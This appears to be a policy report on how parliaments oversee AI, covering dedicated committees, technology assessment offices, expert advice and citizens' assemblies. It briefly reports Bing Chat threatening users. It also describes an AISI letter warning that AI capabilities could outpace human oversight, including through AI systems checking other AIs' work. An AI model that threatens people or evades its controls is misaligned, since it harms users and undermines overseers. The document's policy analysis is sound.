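At an IPU webinar in May 2026, Geoghegan, the deputy chair of Ireland's AI committee, argued that it should be permanent because it gets what the IPU calls a "helicopter view" of AI across government, its members build up expertise, and the work has no natural end. The last reason is the most convincing. When the mandate runs out, Ireland's 15 AI regulators will still be fairly new to the job, and the members best prepared to check on them would go back to other subjects. But as deputy chair, Geoghegan is not a neutral judge of whether the committee should continue. The Irish experience also can't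 show whether another committee, such as the enterprise committee, would have done the job as well with the same staff and time.

### South Africa's communications committee

South Africa's National Assembly has left AI to its Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies, which also deals with broadcasting and the post office. The committee has been scrutinising the government's plans for a national AI policy. According to the IPU, the plans would create a regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and an AI safety hub. An insurance fund could also compensate people harmed by an algorithm when it is unclear who is legally liable.

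The government published a draft for comment in early 2026. Members of the public pointed out that AI had written parts of it, and the government withdrew the draft. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni, concluded that AI governance has to follow the values it is meant to protect, such as transparency.

It is understandable that the committee missed the AI-written passages, and a specialist committee might have missed them too. People are bad at spotting machine-written text, and a few months on an AI committee probably wouldn't change that. Publishing the draft early did more good, because it gave many readers the chance to find the problem before the policy took effect.

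The South African committee has one clear advantage over the Irish one. South Africa's portfolio committees handle the bills in their field, so the members who find a gap in the law can also work on the law that fills it. The committee found that the country's data protection and cybercrime laws weren't designed for harms such as biased algorithms or synthetic content, and it intends to amend the Electronic Communications Act. The disadvantage is that its members must divide their time between AI, broadcasting and the post, and they have less influence over AI in a hospital or a police force, since other committees oversee the departments responsible.

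### The European Parliament's special committee

In June 2020, before most legislatures had paid much attention to AI, the European Parliament voted to set up a temporary committee on it. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) had 33 members and a one-year term, which Parliament later extended by six months. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted its report. The report argued that the European Union was falling behind in AI and that the law should regulate particular uses according to their risk rather than the technology itself. Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

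The report was not binding, and it came late. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about seven months into AIDA's work and more than a year before Parliament adopted the report. AIDA couldn't amend the proposal, because only Parliament's standing committees handle legislation. Several of those committees wanted to lead on the bill, and they took until December 2021 to agree that the internal market and civil liberties committees would lead jointly. Because AIDA had no claim to the bill, its existence did nothing to prevent that dispute.

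The knowledge AIDA's members gained proved more useful than the committee's report. The civil liberties committee chose Tudorache as its lead negotiator on the AI Act, Voss handled the legal affairs committee's opinion, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2024. It is hard to say how much of the Act came from AIDA, since the Commission had already chosen to regulate by risk. But Tudorache and Voss had spent 18 months hearing evidence on AI, which is more preparation than most legislators get before they negotiate a law.

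### What Congress has already tried

In February 2024 the US House of Representatives set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which reported that December. *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), from CRA, an association of computing researchers, lists the task force's principles, which included taking an incremental approach and leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector. The task force expired at the end of that Congress.

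In *congress should renew the bipartisan ai task force*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for a standing committee or a permanent task force. It said that wasting the countless hours members and staff had spent learning would be a "grave mistake". But the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, refused to reconvene the bipartisan task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*, and in December 2025 the Democrats set up their own commission, a party body with no official powers.

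Such bodies have a poor record of producing legislation. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported in September 2026 that working groups and new committees had so far failed to advance AI bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. The reason may be divisions in Congress more than the committees themselves, but anyone who proposes another committee should explain what would be different about it.

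### The dispute of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked for a bipartisan select committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, did the same on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith 2026, MeriTalk) describes Luján's argument that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" because it affects biotechnology, energy, financial markets and much else. Luján also wrote that AI was moving faster than the Senate's committees and technical capacity could handle. He thought caucuses and working groups had helped members learn but couldn't replace an institution that keeps its expertise and conducts oversight year after year.

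The case for a dedicated AI committee seems stronger on expertise than on speed. A new committee needs a chair, staff and rules before it can start work. The British business committee, an ordinary departmental one, produced a report five weeks after its October hearing, whereas AIDA took a year and a half.

After the midterms, the idea came up in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had endorsed neither, wrote to both men on 19 November asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules for companies. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement and creating a select committee with the "power and resources" to help it keep pace with AI.

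Hickenlooper added that the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. This fits badly with the bipartisan committee that Gallego and Luján asked for. Republicans have little reason to join a committee whose purpose is partly to make the other party look good, and without them the committee would be much less able to produce a bill that can survive a veto.

Van Hollen supported the idea and spoke of a joint committee, with members from both houses, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also calls for involving both houses. It warns about automated AI research and development, where AI systems do the work of improving AI, and argues that the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint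 committee would keep the two houses from duplicating work, but both would have to agree to create it.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. The doubts weren't confined to Republicans. Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the plan. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

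Chairs have an interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but they also have practical reasons to object. The Commerce Committee's staff know the agencies that would enforce an AI law, and a bill that had to satisfy one more committee could easily take longer. Wyden's request was also fair, because neither Luján's letter nor Hickenlooper's specified who would sit on the committee or what it would cover.

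Supporters mainly answer that the committee would complement the existing ones and take nothing away from them, as Luján and Hickenlooper both said. That should reassure their chairs, but it also weakens the proposal, because a committee that takes nothing from the others probably won't get to handle bills.

On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who hadn't stated his position. His spokeswoman had told the Associated Press that he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, so he may well prefer to work through them. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select panel.

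### A caucus or a commission instead

House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November without waiting for their leaders. It already had more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The Associated Press credited the launch to three Democrats, which makes the caucus sound more partisan than it is. The caucus plans to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened, then inform Congress's response.

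A caucus is quick to set up because it doesn't take jurisdiction from existing committees, but it is an informal group with no staff of its own and no power to summon anyone. It could be useful in the first few days after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when a formal committee might still be drafting letters. But it would depend on what the company chose to tell its members, and a company with something to hide could ignore their questions.

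Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government. Her precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She argues that Congress isn't prepared and that a commission can build a consensus quickly. But Congress didn't create the 9/11 Commission until November 2002, more than a year after the attacks. The commission reported in July 2004, and the law that reorganised American intelligence passed that December. Baird also calls for some measures right away, without waiting for a commission, including independent reviewers inside AI companies.

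### Industry influence

Giving one small committee responsibility for AI could make lobbying easier, since a company would have to win over only a dozen or two members instead of several committees. Members with AI companies in their districts may also be the most eager to join, much as members from farming areas tend to join agriculture committees.

The House Democrats' commission on AI shows why people worry about industry influence on such bodies. Its members are Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer, Valerie Foushee, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone. Gottheimer, a former Microsoft executive, received between $1 million and $5 million from his holdings in the company in a single year, according to Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025). He says an independent manager controls his investments, according to MS NOW. Truthout's *Democrats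 Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million from the AI industry and its investors, endorsed him in April even though he had no primary challenger. The super PAC also spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

These connections don't prove that money changed anyone's position. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, would attract technology money whatever her views. But a commission whose members all had such ties was a poor choice for a party that wanted voters to trust its AI policy.

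But keeping AI with the standing committees doesn't solve the problem. Lofgren is also in line to chair the House science committee and has named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that after the election, more than 50 groups asked the two leaders not to let allies of the big technology companies chair key committees. The groups wanted chairs who refuse money from the industry's super PACs and support binding rules. A single committee would at least be easier for journalists and campaigners to watch, but a committee's membership and who funds its members' campaigns probably matter more than whether it is new.

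### Power over bills

In Congress, a bill goes to the committees responsible for its subject, and most bills die there. A select committee has only the powers its house gives it. The Senate's select committee on intelligence handles legislation, while the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, created in 2023, can investigate but can't send a bill to the floor.

Even so, that House committee helped produce a major law. In March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill two days later by 50 votes to none, and a revised version became law in April. A select committee can therefore get legislation passed without formal power over it if the committee with that power cooperates. An AI committee would need the same cooperation from chairs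 who, according to Semafor, are now lobbying against its creation.

Congress can also guarantee a vote on a committee's proposals. In 2011 it set up a joint select committee on the deficit and promised that both houses would vote on its plan without amendments. The committee's six Democrats and six Republicans never agreed on a plan, so neither house voted. No committee structure could stop President Trump, who has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed, from vetoing an AI bill.

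The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the closest precedent for a powerful committee on one dangerous technology. From 1946 it handled nuclear legislation for both houses, and its members came to know the subject very well. They also became advocates of nuclear power, and critics accused them of neglecting its safety. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among other committees. An AI committee would have less of a government programme to promote, but the case is still a warning against giving one group of members sole charge of a technology for 30 years.

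A better arrangement for Congress would be a select committee with its own technical staff and the power to summon witnesses. Its members would also sit on the committees that handle AI bills. The chairs of those committees would keep their jurisdictions, and members who had heard the evidence would help amend the bills, as Tudorache and Voss did in Brussels. A review every few years would let the House or Senate change the select committee's membership if it had grown too close to the industry.

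The House could do this sooner than the Senate. It will settle its select committees in the rules package it adopts in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), and the package needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can block a resolution unless 60 members vote to end debate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, would need some Republican votes.

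## Where can legislators get independent advice on AI?

A committee with its own technical staff would still rely on others for most of its facts about frontier AI. The companies that build the models know the most about them, followed by the few governments that test them. Companies publish test results and some incident reports, so Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups exaggerated when they told Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI 2026). But companies choose what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

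Many governments know little more about AI than their legislators do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that these governments lack the technical understanding to police AI and rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. Britain is better placed because AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

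The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to AISI's website. Parliament gets only what AISI publishes, what its staff tell committees and what ministers pass on.

### The letter Burnham read to MPs

The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records that 15 committee chairs questioned Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026. Liam Byrne asked him about AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that a letter from the AI Security Institute had arrived the day before. He read out two passages from the letter, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy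 Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and promised to publish the rest that afternoon.

The two AISI directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They therefore warned that AI capabilities could outpace human oversight. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun. If so, a parliament that waits for clear signs will not act until self-improvement is already under way.

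Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised the evidence in the letter. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half of one at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any new model being developed fully autonomously, but de Zoete and Burnikell thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

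The directors also explained why they were so uncertain. Progress could slow if companies ran short of computing power or new training data, or if AI systems stayed bad at interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data also came from the companies' own estimates, and six days of work by an agent may not be worth six days of a good researcher's time. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer*, published the same day, notes that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The letter is therefore strong evidence that companies are handing a lot of work to AI and that AISI is worried about it, but weaker evidence of how much faster AI is improving.

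MPs could have learned some of this without Burnham. Anthropic had published its 26% figure in September, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already made two years of test results public, and Byrne's committee had questioned de Zoete in October. But MPs couldn't have known that AISI had reached this conclusion and sent it to the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI published the letter at Burnham's request. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Two days before the session, he had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research, but MPs have only his office's brief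 account of those calls.

Burnham wanted to talk about AI, and the letter helped him do it. A prime minister who preferred to talk about growth could have ignored the letter. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised in a 2025 letter to keep both houses informed about AISI's work, but this doesn't bind his successors.

The chairs also had no chance to prepare questions about the AI Security Institute's four-page letter (2026), because the government put it online at 15:24 on the day of the session. Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening, after the questioning was over. AISI could avoid this problem by sending such warnings to the relevant committee chairs when it sends them to the prime minister, in confidence if necessary.

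### How parliamentary technology assessment works

Parliamentary technology assessment is the impartial study of a technology's effects, done by or for a parliament. Legislatures have used it for half a century to get advice from neither companies nor ministers.

A study usually starts with a request from a committee or a suggestion from the staff. In most offices, a board or committee with members from several parties decides which studies go ahead. This makes it harder for any party to dismiss the results, since its own members agreed to the question. The staff then narrow the topic to something that can be researched, for example from "AI and jobs" to how many call-centre jobs AI is likely to replace in five years and which kinds of retraining have worked.

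Next, the researchers read the published evidence, interview experts, companies and people the technology affects, and sometimes commission new work. Danish assessors also developed the consensus conference, which brings in lay people. Outside reviewers with differing views then check a draft. The report usually sets out several options and their likely effects without recommending one. Researchers can estimate how much a safety rule would delay a new medicine, but members decide whether the rule is worth the delay.

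A short briefing may take a few months to prepare and a full study a year or two. By then, a company may have replaced the AI model that prompted the work. The delay matters less for questions that change slowly, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm.

### Why Congress closed its office

The US Congress created the first such body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Members wanted their own source of advice after struggling to judge the government's claims about projects such as a supersonic airliner. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, ran its board. The office published about 750 reports.

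In November 1994, Republicans won both houses after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress itself. They argued that the Office of Technology Assessment's reports came too late to be useful and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some also thought the office favoured the Democrats. Its studies in the 1980s had cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence system, and many conservatives still remembered this. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save the office, but it closed in September 1995.

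The complaint about speed was fair, since some reports took two years or more, but closing OTA saved only about $22 million a year. OTA's balanced board protected it while the old majority lasted, but the newly elected Republicans had played no part in choosing its studies and could end it by refusing to fund it. An office that gave Congress unwelcome advice about AI would face the same danger. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA by funding it again.

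The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, now does some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. It set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO's April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment found that companies generally weren't reporting details of their systems' energy and water use. GAO can demand records from federal agencies, but it had no comparable way to make the companies disclose this information.

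### What European parliaments do instead

European parliaments have kept their offices, and they disagree about who should write the reports.

| Body | Founded | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| OPECST, French parliament | 1983 | Deputies and senators, with staff |
| STOA, European Parliament | 1987 | Outside researchers, under contract |
| POST, UK Parliament | 1989 | Parliamentary staff and visiting research fellows |
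| TAB, German Bundestag | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract |
| Austrian parliament (no office of its own) | – | The Austrian Academy of Sciences, on commission |

In France, the 18 deputies and 18 senators on OPECST hold the hearings and sign the reports themselves, so each report has an author who can help turn it into law. In 1990 the deputy Christian Bataille wrote its report on nuclear waste, and a year later parliament passed a law that followed much of it and still bears his name. But politicians may stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support the bill they want.

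Staff at the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) write briefings of about four pages, ask outside experts to review them and make no recommendations. Busy MPs might read something that short, but a briefing that takes no side seldom starts an argument in the chamber. Researchers at Germany's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) are further from politics because they work for a research institute, though the Bundestag's research committee chooses their topics.

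OPECST has been the most ambitious on AI. In November 2024 it published a report on what would follow ChatGPT, with 18 recommendations, some meant for the AI summit France hosted in February 2025. A deputy from the far-right National Rally, a conservative senator and a Socialist senator wrote it. Few other AI documents have united politicians from such different parties, though it is hard to tell whether the report changed anything at the summit.

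Assessment can be quick. TAB published a study of ChatGPT in April 2023, about five months after the chatbot's release. In 2020 STOA published an early study of how European data protection law applies to AI. It concluded that the law was compatible with AI but gave developers too little guidance. In January 2025 POST published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare. The Austrian Academy of Sciences submitted its monitoring report in November 2024 and, according to the IPU, drew attention to modified malicious code and to fraud that generative AI tailors to each victim.

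None of these studies was mainly about loss of control. POST's staff could explain the argument over recursive self-improvement clearly, but they could not test it, since they have no access to unreleased models and would depend on AISI or the companies for data. They could still usefully set out where experts disagree and why, which AISI's directors had little room to do in a four-page letter.

It is hard to say how much influence this advice has had on AI policy. Researchers have measured the influence of select committees by counting accepted recommendations, but that doesn't work for offices that don't make any. Members also rarely say in a speech that a briefing changed their minds.

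### Staff experts and training

A parliament can also employ specialists who answer members' questions directly. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a permanent legislative consultancy, which in 2024 published a comparison of ways to regulate AI, according to the IPU. British select committees hire part-time specialist advisers, often academics, for particular inquiries.

In the United States, outside organisations pay for technologists to spend a year or so in congressional offices. A short-staffed office gets a skilled person for free, but the funder influences which skills the office gets. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy, which prioritised catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for many of these fellows. The fellows may have given excellent advice, but a senator whose only AI specialist came through such a programme would benefit from consulting someone else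 as well.

Some members train themselves. Congressman Don Beyer, who co-chairs the new AI caucus, enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. Most members can't spare the time, and they don't need to know how to build a model. A short course should teach them what a safety test can and can't show, so that they notice when a witness says a model "passed" without saying what would have counted as failing. Politicians can apparently learn fast. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had raised everyone's understanding "far beyond where it was just a few months ago", though Burnham had reason to praise a minister he appointed.

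### Confidential briefings

Some information about frontier AI shouldn't be public, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon or how AISI bypassed a company's safeguards. Governments can share it with legislators in private. In July 2023, American defence and intelligence officials held the first classified briefing on AI for all senators.

In September 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham replied that AI brought risks and solutions and said members from all sides could join the government's discussion of AI. Joining might have given Davey more information than his question did, but he couldn't have used that information freely.

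A member who learns something in confidence can't raise it in a debate or ask an outside scientist whether it is true. The government also chooses what to show, and an alarming briefing is hard to challenge when nobody else has seen the evidence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee partly addresses this problem. Its small group of MPs and peers regularly sees secret material, learns to notice what is missing and publishes reports, although the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed. A similar right to see AISI's unpublished test results would be more useful to Parliament than occasional invitations to briefings.

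### Conflicts of interest

People who understand frontier AI have often worked for the companies that build it, or hope to. In a letter to Narayan dated 4 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had accepted what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA job. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

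Onwurah also asked whether a conflict of interest could be too big to manage through recusal, meaning that the person stays out of certain decisions. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA considered a grant that affected Anthropic, but he would still know which research ideas the agency found promising, and he couldn't forget them in his other job. That would be a problem even without misconduct, so she was right to ask about the arrangement and not just Clifford's honesty.

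Legislators can't solve the problem by refusing to hear anyone with ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues cite research that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. They also examined an article by 17 researchers who argued that governments should require strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI policies. Five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article didn't list, including Meta's vice-president of AI research. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

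Their argument about evidence could still be right, but a legislator who took it for purely academic advice would have missed something she needed to know. Advisers to parliaments, including experts who work for safety campaigns, should publicly declare their employers, shares and funders.

### When the experts disagree

On 26 January 2026 Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, spoke to Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. Such groups are informal and have no official powers, but they let MPs and peers meet experts without waiting for an inquiry, much as Canada's cross-party caucus on emerging technology does. Outside organisations often help to run them. CMS, a law firm that sits on the group's advisory board and sells advice on AI regulation, published the account of the meeting, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial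 Intelligence* (2026).

LeCun told members that worrying about superintelligence now was "like worrying about turbo jets in 1915". He argued that language is simple compared with the physical world, so people mistake fluent systems for intelligent ones. He wanted rules for the use of AI but none for research and development, which he said would kill open-source AI and leave a few big companies in control. When members asked whether Britain needed an AI bill, he said yes, if it would speed up progress, for example through infrastructure, but he thought regulating the technology itself would do harm.

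The other three experts didn't argue for a general law either. Bob de Caux, from a software company, preferred rules for each sector, and the physicist Viv Kendon thought it was too early. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning, said regulators needed to understand the technology first and shouldn't copy the American or European approach. Three days later, peers in the Lords heard several speakers call for a moratorium on superintelligence and quote Nobel laureates in support. Members who attended only the first meeting would have come away with a very different idea of what experts think from those who attended only the second.

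LeCun had an interest too, because he had recently left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI from large language models. He stood to gain if people believed that language models were a dead end. But he had held that view for years before he founded the company, and members would have learned more by pressing him on his forecast. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so they could have asked whether he meant that superintelligence was 24 years away. They could also have asked what result in the next year would change his mind.

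In October some 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for a body to set industry-wide containment standards and publish serious safety incidents. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with LeCun. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that LeCun didn't sign because he thought the recent incidents mostly showed engineering mistakes, not an existential risk. Counting signatures can't settle this disagreement for members, because only people who agree with an open letter sign it.

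Numerical estimates of the risk don't settle the question either. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think such estimates are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. That objection would also apply to any calculation showing that the risk is tiny.

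Casper and colleagues argue that governments should respond to this kind of uncertainty with policies that produce evidence. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, so a good record can mislead. Incident reporting is one such policy, and it doesn't require members to decide who is right about superintelligence. De Caux, who opposed an AI bill, recommended incident reporting to the parliamentary group in January. Incident reports would also help test LeCun's view, because a long series of ordinary engineering mistakes should look different from systems that keep finding new ways round their controls.

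LeCun also agreed with his opponents that today's AI agents are too difficult to control. He told the group that future AI systems wouldn't resemble them for that reason. But companies were already using such agents, which raised the question of what those companies should be required to do about them in the meantime.

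## How can a parliament host a public deliberation on AI?

When experts disagree about AI, members of parliament still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Opinion polls are a limited guide because most people answer in seconds and have barely discussed the subject. A citizens' assembly gives a group of residents several days to question experts and argue with each other before they recommend anything. Organisers choose its members by lot (sortition) and use quotas to make the group resemble the population.

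### From question to reply

The organisers start by choosing a question, and a bad one can spoil the deliberation. "What should we do about AI?" is too broad to answer in a few weekends, and "How can we make the most of AI?" assumes that people want more of it. A parliament concerned about frontier AI might ask what a company should have to prove before it releases a more capable model, and who should check the proof. Members of parliament could use the answer when they amend a bill.

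Next, the organisers invite thousands of people at random. Most never reply, and those who do tend to have more education than average, so organisers try to make it easier for others to take part. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), Belgium's EU Council presidency describes how the country's foreign ministry recruited 60 people for a panel on AI. The ministry paid each of them €320 for three weekends, arranged childcare, and offered a hotel to anyone who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. People who weren't online could sign up by phone or post.

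The organisers then draw the members from the volunteers, and the members spend a day or more learning about the subject. They hear from speakers with different views and question them. An independent advisory group often checks the choice of speakers. This check is important for AI because many experts have ties to the industry.

Members do most of their deliberating at small tables. A neutral facilitator at each table helps quieter members speak and keeps confident ones from dominating. Organisers usually reshuffle the tables so that members hear a wider range of opinions. Each table drafts proposals, and the full assembly amends and combines them.

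Then the members vote. A published count is more useful to a legislator than a statement that the assembly "agreed", because a proposal that passed by 21 votes to 19 would probably divide the public as well. The final report should give the proposals in the members' own words, along with the reasons members gave for voting against them.

The last step is a reply from the parliament or government, setting out which proposals it accepts, which it rejects and why. Politicians should promise this reply, and set a date for it, before the assembly meets. If they wait until they have read the proposals, they can ignore the ones they don't like.

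### Who gets a seat

Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, and 240 of them have degrees, in a country where 30% of people do. A simple draw would give every volunteer a 10% chance and select about 24 graduates, twice as many as their share of the population would give them. To weight the draw, the organisers reserve 12 seats (30%) for graduates and 28 for everyone else. Each graduate then has a 5% chance (12 in 240), and each of the other 160 volunteers has a 17.5% chance (28 in 160).

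This looks unfair to the graduates only if one ignores the people who never volunteered. If the organisers had sent 10,000 letters to a representative sample, 3,000 would have gone to graduates and 7,000 to non-graduates.

| | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteered | 240 (8%) | 160 (2.3%) |
| Got a seat | 12 | 28 |
| Chance for a volunteer | 5% | 17.5% |
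| Chance for somebody who received a letter | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Graduates were three and a half times as likely to volunteer, but the weighted draw exactly offsets this. Among people who received a letter, graduates and non-graduates have the same average chance of a seat.

The draw can't correct for people's reasons for not volunteering. Of the 7,000 people without degrees, 6,840 didn't volunteer, and they may be less interested in politics, more afraid of looking foolish or simply too tired after work. The 28 who get seats are drawn from the 160 who did volunteer. They bring the non-graduate share of seats up to 70%, but they may not think like the people who didn't volunteer. Organisers can add a quota for opinions about AI, but they can only balance the characteristics they think to ask about.

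Forty people are also too few to reliably include every view. If 5% of the population hold a certain view, there is about a 13% chance that a random group of 40 contains nobody who holds it. A vote of 24 to 16 in such a group shouldn't be read as a poll showing that the public is split 60 to 40.

In practice, organisers have to meet several quotas at once, such as age, sex, region and education, and a volunteer with an unusual combination of these traits can have almost no chance of a seat. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues found this problem in a widely used selection method. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), they described an alternative that keeps volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

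A Swiss assembly on AI shows how much of the bias a weighted draw can remove. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final 40. About 17% of the university-educated volunteers therefore got a seat, compared with 28% of the others. The organisers thought the technical subject had discouraged some people from answering, and the draw could not include them.

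Belgium tried to correct the bias earlier, by sending half of its 16,200 letters to people in worse-off social and economic groups. In all, 1,170 people signed up, but those who hadn't gone beyond lower secondary school still made up about 17% of the panel, short of the 22% target. The ministry also took its names from a commercial database covering three million of the country's nearly 12 million residents, so most Belgians had no chance of getting a letter. Switzerland's organisers got their addresses from the national statistics office, which is a better source.

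### Five ways to connect an assembly to a parliament

An assembly can be well run and still have no connection to lawmakers. Parliaments have tried several ways to link the two.

| Model | Who chooses the subject | Who deliberates | What parliament does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Both houses, on a proposal from the government | 99 residents | Usually sends the report to a joint committee |
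| British select committees | The committees | 108 residents, in the largest case | The committees use the report in their own work |
| Brussels | The parliament, sometimes at residents' request | 45 residents and 15 members | Members vote and explain any refusal |
| East Belgium | A permanent council of 24 residents | 25 to 50 residents | Discusses the proposals and gives reasons for rejecting any |
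| Denmark | A technology assessment board | About 15 residents | Nothing fixed |

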